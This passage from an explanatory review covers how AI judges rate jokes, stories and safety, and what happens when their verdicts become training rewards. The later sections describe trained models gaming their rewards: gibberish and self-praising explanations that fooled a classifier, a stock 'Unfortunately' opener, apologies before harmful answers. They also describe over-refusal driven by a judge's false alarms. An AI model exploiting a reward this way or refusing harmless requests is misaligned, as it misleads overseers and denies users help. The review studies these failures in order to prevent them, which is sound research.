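| Upvoting a story (r/WritingPrompts) | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
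| Accepting a paper (a machine-learning conference) | not reported | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Accepting an answer (Stack Overflow, a programming site) | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |

The two r/Jokes tasks come close to comparing safety with taste on the same kind of text. Moderators apply the forum's posted rules, while readers vote for what they enjoy. As the hypothesis predicts, the criteria capture more of the moderators' decisions (96%) than of the readers' votes (85%), but the difference is modest. The tasks differ much more in predictability, with even the full model reaching only 0.760 on upvotes, compared with 0.923 on removals. Most of the judge's advantage on rule-breaking therefore comes from the decisions being easier to predict, and only a little from people being able to put more of the standard into words.

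The average for fiction may overstate how hard it is to put taste into written criteria. It includes a task that pools moderators' decisions from four Reddit communities that enforce different rules, and on that task the criteria capture only 27% of the predictable preference. When the researchers fitted the criteria to each community separately, AUC rose from 0.606 for the pooled task to between 0.696 and 0.837. Without the pooled task, the average for fiction would rise to about 77%.

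Written criteria predicted editors' choices of the year's best very short stories about as well as the full model did, but neither did much better than chance. The full model was better at predicting follower counts of online serials, but this may be because the judge scored those texts badly. Story upvotes are the best evidence that readers share a taste that written criteria miss.

### What the criteria miss in stories

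Some of the gap for stories may come from posting time rather than the writing. Early replies on Reddit get more votes, and posting time and order alone predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. When Spangher and colleagues adjusted for timing and other irrelevant clues, the gap fell from 0.097 to 0.037. Comparing only stories posted at similar points reduced the gap by about 30%. The full model may therefore have learned some features of early posts as well as features that readers liked.

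A broader adjustment removed the part of the full model's score that correlated with 70 irrelevant clues. The full model still reached 0.737 on stories, above the estimated limit for written criteria, but it passed this test on only three of the 13 tasks. On the other ten, including joke upvotes, it fell to or below the level of the criteria. Spangher and colleagues consider the test too strict because it also removes real quality that correlates with a clue such as length. Even so, the result leaves the smaller gaps between the full model and the criteria in doubt.

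Another experiment suggests that a short description can convey most of what matters in a story. A judge described each story in 60 words without seeing its votes or any criteria, and the researchers trained a model on the descriptions alone. With all the training data, this model scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions closed 77% of the gap between the criteria and the full stories. In a smaller version of the test, rewriting the descriptions as plot summaries with no evaluative language made almost no difference.

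The descriptions covered the content of the stories. A comic twist or subversion appeared in 41% of the descriptions of upvoted stories and 31% of the others. This is evidence that readers don't respond mainly to rhythm or voice that no summary could convey. But the model still had to learn from thousands of votes which kinds of story win, so the result doesn't show that anyone can state the readers' standard.

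Two people also read texts that scored much higher with the full model than with the criteria, and noticed clear writing, twists and novelty. Novelty is especially hard to judge when reading one text at a time, because it depends on what other people have already written. The full model had read thousands of other texts from the same source.

The difference affects which stories a developer would select. Among stories written for the same prompt, the full model's top choice was a popular one about 6 percentage points more often than the other model's.

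### Knowing what counts and how much

Written criteria capture 85% of what a model can predict about joke upvotes, yet zero-shot judges did badly on oogiri answers and Cards Against Humanity. Unlike those judges, the criteria drew on human preferences twice. The researchers found the criteria by looking at which jokes people had liked, then used people's choices again to decide how much each criterion should count.

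The second step matters because no single criterion predicts much. On r/Jokes, the strongest predictors were how shareable a joke was (0.613) and how well it misdirected the reader (0.607), but the combined criteria reached 0.721. A zero-shot judge has to guess how much weight to give each criterion. The judges in the oogiri study, for example, seem to have given novelty too much weight and relatability too little, although both qualities are easy to name.

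In *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of replies, mostly from chatbots, on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail, and chose an overall winner. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which reply had more of an attribute. In one pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which reply was better. All 19 found one reply more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the other more insightful.

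The 85.9% figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and every comparison in which a judge changed its answer when the order of the replies changed, so difficult comparisons are less likely to count. When judges disagreed on the winner, they still agreed on which reply was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2%. The high figure for harmfulness fits the earlier finding that judges agree more about overt harm.

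The researchers then estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's choices. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These priorities were stable within each judge but differed considerably between judges.

The researchers used reference labels to learn new weights for the attributes, without retraining the judges. This raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain falls from 5.5 points to 4 if one dataset with unusually obvious differences in style is excluded.

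They also compared learned weights with a rubric that named the same six attributes. The learned weights were more accurate for three of the four judges tested and almost equal for the fourth. A rubric usually lists what a judge should consider but not how to decide when a reply is better on one criterion and worse on another.

A safety policy often includes a rule for combining its criteria. Under Alloula and colleagues' policy, high severity in one category is enough to make a text unsafe, so the judge doesn't have to weigh violence against sexual content. Nobody has an equally clear rule for weighing a joke's surprise against its relevance, and the right balance may vary by audience.

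Learned weights don't explain every result, though. Spangher and colleagues also had their judge predict each text's outcome directly, without criteria. It scored 0.607 on story upvotes, well below the 0.665 for weighted criteria, but 0.724 on joke upvotes, about the same as the criteria. A zero-shot judge can therefore do reasonably well on at least one kind of joke. The judge's training may have captured what Reddit's readers like, or it may have included the popular jokes themselves, which the researchers couldn't rule out.

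### Standards that differ from model to model

Two judges can understand the same text and still reach different verdicts if they give different weights to its qualities. Lyu, Kim and colleagues studied this in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026). They asked six smaller or older models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge creativity.

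On average, the models considered 17 of the 26 standards important. They put novelty first, as much research on creativity does, but largely dismissed social and commercial context, such as whether a product is fashionable or comes from a well-known brand. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each considered 20 standards important, while Gemini chose only 11 and Claude 12. The models' ratings were so distinctive that a statistical model sorted them into six groups, each containing ratings from only one language model.

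A model may not judge by what it says is important, so Lyu and colleagues also had the models rate 1,103 ideas people had written for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with the average ratings of three trained human raters. Individual models ranged from 0.41 for Claude and Gemini to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. The models that accepted more standards agreed more closely with people. That fits the researchers' explanation, but with only six models, some other difference between them could be responsible.

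In another experiment, 1,195 people and the same models judged 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some saw only a description of the product, and others also saw information about its market and reputation. The added information significantly changed people's creativity ratings but left the models' ratings largely unchanged.

Ignoring a famous brand is a fault only if the aim is to predict how people will respond, and it may be a virtue in judging the idea alone. Psychologists had already written down all 26 criteria, so the models' difference from people doesn't come from a standard that people can't state. The models had the list but gave some of the criteria little weight. A developer could ask a judge to consider context, though the results on rubrics suggest that learning the weights from human ratings would work better.

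### When models don't understand the criteria

Written criteria also fail if the judge misunderstands them. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher and colleagues tested how well one model can pass a concept to another. The first model labeled texts according to a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second saw only the labeled texts and wrote down the criterion it thought the first had used. The researchers then checked whether the two criteria produced the same labels on new texts.

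Researchers tested 14 open models of different sizes on 1,270 concepts. The models could already convey 321 of them about as well as simple rules that a program can check. For another 884, results were still improving as models became more capable. Results for the remaining 65 stopped improving below that level, and even GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, didn't reach it on any of them. Many of these 65 concern identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes. Adding examples to the definition barely helped.

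The test uses no human labels, so two models can succeed by sharing a rule that people would consider wrong. It is therefore only limited evidence that written criteria will eventually work for nearly everything. The grouping is also uncertain for 163 of the 1,270 concepts, which had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same group when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled data.

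The estimates for humor and fiction have the same limitation. A language model scored all the written criteria, so the 85% for joke upvotes reflects how well that model could use them, and a person might do better or worse. No expert in comedy or fiction wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might have found criteria that the automated search missed.

### Other explanations

Disagreement among raters, which is common when they compare similar jokes, can't easily explain the articulability gap, because the criteria and the full model predict the same decisions and noise in those decisions limits both. For conference papers, the gap was about the same whether the reviewers were unanimous (0.136) or divided (0.125). Across tasks, the share that the criteria missed was almost uncorrelated with how predictable the decisions were.

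Disagreement between people limits how accurate any judge of jokes can be, even one with perfect criteria. This is a separate problem from whether a model can understand a criterion. *Articulation Upper Bounds* looked for studies of how well people agree on the concepts that models can pass on or are getting better at passing on. People agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 concepts with such studies, including how much a joke makes people laugh.

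Harder test pairs probably explain some of the difference between published results on safety and on writing. WritingPreferenceBench mostly compares competent texts with good ones, while many of the safety checks included obvious refusals. But this can't explain the gap between the criteria and the full model within a task, because both were tested on the same texts. Among tasks where the full model did about equally well, this gap still ranged from 0% to 44%.

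Models may also have learned less about taste than about safety. Spangher and colleagues counted phrases associated with six fields in a large collection of training text and found no link between how common the phrases were and how much the criteria missed. This is weak evidence against the idea, because counting a few phrases is a poor way to measure how much a model has learned about literary quality. The researchers also compared models before and after chatbot training, but the models judged too poorly before it for the comparison to show what effect the training had.

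None of the 42 tasks measures the safety of chatbot replies, so the study can't test this explanation where it seems most plausible. Developers train models heavily on safety policies, and judges follow an unfamiliar safety policy less accurately than a familiar one, even when it is just as explicit. Some of their success on safety must therefore come from training rather than the written rule. But most judges correctly applied a made-up policy against ball sports, which they had probably not seen in training, so a clear written rule can be enough without training on it, at least when it doesn't conflict with what the judge has already learned.

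## What happens when these verdicts become training rewards

When a developer uses a judge's verdicts as training rewards, a mistake that would do little harm in grading one story can affect everything the trained model writes afterwards. The extent of the harm depends on whether the judge's mistakes point in different directions or always favor the same kind of text.

### How AI-feedback training works

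In AI-feedback training, or RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge grades them, and a training algorithm makes the favored ones more likely. The developer then repeats this with new prompts and the model's latest answers. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the whole group written for the same prompt:

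advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Most versions also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point.

Using a model's verdicts as training rewards goes back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022). Bai and colleagues gave a model a list of written principles and had it choose which of two answers followed them better. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested AI labels on summarization and dialogue. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) credits them with showing that AI labels can replace human ones at scale.

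For safety, the judge now often checks each answer against a list of rules, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did for Khursheed and colleagues. For open-ended writing, developers mostly use rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that a rubric draw on expert knowledge, list common errors, give important criteria more weight, and use only criteria that a judge can check without outside context. A judge can check whether a medical answer mentions side effects this way, but not whether a piece of writing is original.

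*Writer-R1* (2026), a project on open-ended writing, prompts its judge to act as a rigorous academic reviewer. The judge gives every item a whole-number score and comments on its strengths and possible improvements. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a story-writing model on 13 criteria, adding one every 100 steps and starting with whether the story follows the prompt. Originality comes last, so that the model doesn't give up coherence for novelty. That order seems a sensible precaution, given that the judges in the oogiri study rated answers to the wrong prompt as funny. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) judged its own answers against rubrics during training.

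Checks of these judges tend to be small. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that three judges agreed with people an average of 89.3% of the time on 50 creative-writing cases. Even with a margin of error of about 9 points, that is far above the 54% that zero-shot judges averaged on WritingPreferenceBench, probably because the texts in *R2-Write* were much easier to tell apart.

### Random errors and constant biases

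Suppose a perfect judge would prefer story A to story B in a share P of comparisons, and a real judge flips a share e of those verdicts at random. Some verdicts for A survive, and some verdicts for B turn into verdicts for A, so A's new share is:

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

If P is 0.9 and the judge flips a quarter of its verdicts at random, A's share falls to 0.70, but A still wins. Random errors never change which text wins as long as the error rate, e, is below 0.5. However, they increase the number of labels needed for training. For closely matched texts, that number grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is four when e is 0.25.

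The joke judge in *HumorGen* agreed with the majority of three people on 58.3% of pairs. If all its errors were random, the error rate e would be about 0.42, and the developer would need roughly 36 times as many labels. That might still be affordable, because AI labels are cheap.

Unlike random error, a constant bias does not average out as more labels are collected. Suppose people prefer a plain story to an ornate one 60% of the time. On the logistic scale that reward models use, the plain story leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the judge adds a bonus of 1 for ornate writing, the plain story wins only 36% of the time. More labels make the estimate of that 36% more precise but do not move it closer to 60%.

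A developer can sometimes turn a judge's bias into random error. For example, if a judge favors whichever story it reads first, shuffling the order makes that bias help each story equally often, but shuffling can't fix a stable preference for one style.

### Picking the best of sixteen

A simple calculation shows how hard a biased judge can push a model's style. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, the judge picks its favorite, and the scores follow a normal distribution. The highest of 16 random draws is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected gain on any quality is therefore:

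gain = 1.77 × (correlation between the judge's score and that quality)

Selecting answers with a judge whose scores correlate 0.8 with real quality raises their quality by 1.41 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain is only 0.53. If the judge's scores also correlate 0.5 with some style, such as heavy use of metaphor, the selected answers move 0.88 standard deviations toward that style. With the weaker judge, the style would then change more than the quality.

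A judge with a correlation of 0.8 picks the better of two randomly chosen texts about 80% of the time, and a judge with a correlation of 0.3 does so about 60% of the time. The classifier that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit stories was right 78% of the time, so on similar stories it would be close to the 0.8 judge. Many zero-shot judges of polished writing are closer to the 0.3 judge. For jokes, the oogiri judges' correlations of 0.17 to 0.27 would give gains of 0.30 to 0.48. These figures are rough, and the true gains may be higher because noise in the human ratings lowers the measured correlations.

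Picking from 16 answers leaves the model unchanged. Training repeats this kind of selection thousands of times, and the model can eventually produce text unlike anything the judge was tested on, where the original correlation may no longer hold.

### Refusals and apologies

Language models' judgments of overt harm match people's fairly well, so AI feedback is better suited to training for safety than for literary quality or humour. But if the reward measures only safety, even a fairly accurate judge can make a model refuse too much.

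Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, about the rate in Omni-SafetyBench. If an answer earns 1 when the judge calls it safe and 0 otherwise, a helpful answer to a harmless question earns 0.9 on average, while a refusal earns 1 every time. Training would therefore favor refusing everything. Khursheed and colleagues avoided this by rewarding only answers that were helpful and broke no rules, so a needless refusal earned 0.

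Over-refusal can return if the developer punishes violations more heavily. Suppose a helpful answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and a flagged answer scores −3. If the judge flags a share f of the harmless answers on some topic, answering scores 1 − 4f on average, so refusing scores higher once f is above 25%. Because dangerous-sounding words often cause false alarms, a model trained this way could answer questions about cooking but refuse questions about medication, even if the judge's average error rate looked low.

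Some judges rate a response as safer when it opens with an apology, so a model could also earn a higher reward by apologizing before giving a harmful answer.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a similar habit in its smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained to be honest. The model began nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these replies were truthful, and the paper suggests that the model had learned a phrase that earned a high reward whatever came after it. The study's Llama models developed milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly".

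A judge that keeps flagging violent scenes after a publisher has allowed them will also teach the model to avoid them.

### When several answers are equally good

Most prompts for stories or jokes have many good answers, so a judge's small preferences can determine which ones the model learns to write. GRPO makes this worse because it divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four stories score 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2, and another four score 2, 5, 5 and 8. Both groups get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The first group gives the model as strong a signal as the second, even if its scores differ only because the judge rates stories with semicolons slightly higher.

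For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, and 25 human choices for each of 500 pairs of answers, then compared them with model scores. Reward models and model judges agreed with people less when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed with one another. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because correlations fall whenever the texts vary less in quality. The drop still matters for training, since a model's answers to a single prompt are often similar in quality.

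One preference that could decide such cases is a liking for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias and looked for it in human ratings. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, then measured how likely each answer was according to a base model. People tended to rate the more likely answer as more helpful. The researchers write the reward as:

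reward = true quality + α × ln(probability of the text under the base model) + noise

A positive α means that raters favor typical text. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers can differ in quality, and some of the more typical ones may have been clearer.

The formula also predicts what training does with this bias. If several answers are equally good, an ideal training algorithm raises each one's original probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

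γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose the base model gives two equally good punchlines probabilities of 60% and 40%. With γ = 2 the first rises to 69%, and with γ = 5 it rises to 88%, leaving the second at 12%.

The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text, so a developer can't use their value of 0.57 in it directly. Their estimate also comes from human ratings. Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges rated predictable text higher than people did, which would mean a larger α for AI feedback, but Nik Khah and Bahreini found only small biases of this kind in their judges.

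### How similar the models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 finished chatbots for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and found a lot of repetition. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

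Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

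Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. Neither study measured how often people choose a river or traced the repetition to AI feedback. Shared training data could explain much of the repetition.

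*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate example answers can make its output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. But it notes that training on preferences has been shown to reduce variety.

A prompt can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly for a single answer did, and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) helps explain why this works. When asked to pick among equally likely options, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the correct probabilities, so a model that keeps telling the same joke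 may still be able to produce others.

### Training experiments on stories, jokes and research ideas

The most informative training experiment on writing is Alibaba's *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained the raw model Qwen3-32B-Base in two ways, mostly on Chinese writing tasks. One version learned, using GRPO, from a sequence classifier trained on about 200,000 human preferences. The other learned from a generative reward model that compares two texts and writes a critique before scoring them.

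The second version used a new algorithm that randomly picks one of the model's own answers to each prompt as a reference. The reward model compares the other answers with the reference, and each earns +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm discards prompts where nearly all the answers win or nearly all lose, since the reference was probably unusually bad or good.

| | Classifier | Generative reward model |
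|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human choices, creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Trained model's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Trained model's score on the in-house test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Self-explanation relative to average text length | 22% | 4% |

Some of the text from the model trained on the classifier's rewards turned into gibberish. The model also learned to add long passages explaining how well its answer met the request. By the best-of-16 calculation, the classifier should have provided the better rewards, because its verdicts matched people's more often. WritingBench, a public benchmark with automated scoring, still gave this model the highest score of the models compared.

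The experiment doesn't show that writing a critique caused the improvement, because the two versions also used different algorithms. The scores on the in-house test come from another reward model, which Jia and colleagues trained on preferences from that test. They report that its scores closely match people's judgments.

People did judge a second pair of models, both trained from a version that had already learned from example answers. On 166 prompts, they preferred the model trained with the generative reward model to its starting point 47 times, preferred the starting point 13 times and saw no difference 106 times, which is a clear improvement. Against the classifier-trained model, it won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly a fifth of the time, so people's verdicts don't establish which reward was better.

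Results for jokes are less encouraging. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra had larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked them. They trained a small model to imitate the top ten jokes for each prompt, then trained it further on 6,000 pairs of jokes, each with one ranked high and one ranked low. The second stage made no clear difference. With Llama again as the judge, the model scored 1,128 before that stage and 1,124 after, on a rating scale like the one used in chess.

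The extra training therefore didn't improve the model's ratings, even from the judge that had supplied the preferences. One likely reason is that the first stage had already used the same rankings to choose its examples. Because model judges produced all these ratings, the results don't show whether people found the trained model funnier.

This also matters for the paper's conclusion that AI-written jokes make better training data than human ones. When Ajayi and Mitra trained the model further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They attribute the drop to stand-up material being meant for live delivery. But the judges in the oogiri study overrated AI-written jokes, so the drop may partly reflect the judge's preference for AI writing.

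AI feedback can also make a model's ideas more varied. Kargupta and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to write research proposals. Their reward system used GPT-4.1 as the judge and scored distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance separately. The trained model covered a 27.8% wider range of research directions than the original, and its originality score, as measured by a model judge, rose by 66.2 percentage points.

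### What a model loses by following written criteria

Written criteria predict readers' votes on stories less well than a model trained directly on the votes. Spangher and colleagues tested how well such criteria work for choosing AI-written texts. For each prompt, they generated 18 answers using three models and six styles of instruction, and added the human answers. They then ranked the whole set twice, once with the criteria and once with the full model, which had learned from people's choices.

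The full model's top choice ranked on average at the 70th percentile under the criteria, while the criteria's top choice ranked only at the 60th percentile under the full model. Choosing by the full model therefore kept more of what the criteria measure than choosing by the criteria kept of what the full model measures. Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it.

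Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria favored escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. When one prompt asked for a story about a necromancer, the criteria favored a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with perfect scores for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model picked a first-person account with no dialogue, which scored zero for escalation and payoff and had a perfect score for voice.

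The test itself creates some of the asymmetry. The full model takes the criteria's scores as input along with the text, so its ranking is bound to reflect them to some extent, while the criteria's scores don't draw on anything else the full model learned. The full model also learned from human writing, so it may judge AI stories poorly. The researchers didn't ask people which of the chosen stories they preferred, or train a model on either ranking. The result is a reason to expect that training on written criteria would lose some of what readers like, but it doesn't measure how much.

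Texts that people had already judged provide better evidence. When the two methods chose different stories for the same prompt, the readers' favorite matched the full model's choice 1.5 times as often as it matched the criteria's. For predicting which papers get cited, the ratio was 4.4.

In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) suggest that such losses occur because a rubric adds up separate scores, and no weighted sum can capture how the parts of a story affect each other. A character's psychology, for example, shapes the plot, and the plot limits the tone. Spangher and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation, because their predictions didn't improve when they used methods that can learn such interactions to combine the criteria.

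Zou and Xu instead trained a model on experts' reasoning. They recorded one-on-one interviews with experts about creative decisions, turned them into about 100 written explanations, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the explanations. On 20 literary test items, the model became more sensitive to what the author, the audience and reality required (p = 0.041 in a one-sided test). It showed no significant change on factual items.

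This is weak evidence. A two-sided test would probably have missed the usual threshold, and the two results don't necessarily differ just because only one was significant. The measure is based on the probabilities the model gives to texts, not on human scores. Zou and Xu argue that a model that judges better must also write better because it uses the same probabilities for both, but they didn't test this with readers.

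### Correcting the reward

Training a reward model on human choices is the most direct remedy, and it has worked well for judging Reddit stories and cartoon captions. Some bias remains, because people are biased too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that human preference data can teach a reward model to prefer long answers, certain formatting and flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives a way to check whether a reward model exaggerates such preferences. The method compares how strongly a surface feature correlates with the reward model's choices and with people's choices on the same pairs.

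*Writing-Zero* shows that a reward model can score well before training and still fail during it. The paper's classifier was the most accurate judge of creative writing in the comparison, but it rewarded gibberish once a model had learned to exploit it. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting new human choices on the model's latest writing during training, because that writing may no longer resemble the texts the reward model learned from.

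A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each correlate 0.3 with quality. If their errors are independent, their average score correlates 0.58 with quality, and using it to pick the best of 16 answers gains 1.02 standard deviations in quality, compared with 0.53 for a single judge. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the average score correlates only 0.38 with quality and the gain is 0.66. Averaging doesn't reduce a bonus that all five judges give to the same style.

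Separate rewards for each attribute make it easier to see what a model is learning, but the evidence that they improve writing is mixed. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared an average of separate scores with one overall score from a prompt listing all the criteria. On a creative-writing benchmark scored without human judges, separate scores did 5.0 points better with Qwen2.5-7B but 0.3 points worse with Qwen3-8B.

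The paper's own method did better than both. It adjusts the weights throughout training, giving more weight to criteria on which the model is steadily improving. That may be risky with a weak judge, because a model that has learned to exploit the judge's errors on one criterion also appears to be improving steadily.

If the reward is a simple average of ten criteria, a story that breaks a safety rule loses only a tenth of the possible reward and can make that up with better prose. A safety rule should therefore work as a veto. Kargupta and colleagues took a similar approach to feasibility, scoring each proposal by its lowest-scoring phase, because one impossible phase can make the whole project fail.

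For taste, Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring how much the written criteria miss, and leaving more decisions to people where the criteria miss a lot. People can compare the model's writing from before and after training, without knowing which is which, instead of grading every training example. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop in quality. Reviewers should also read many answers to the same prompt, because a model that gives everyone the same good story can still win every comparison.
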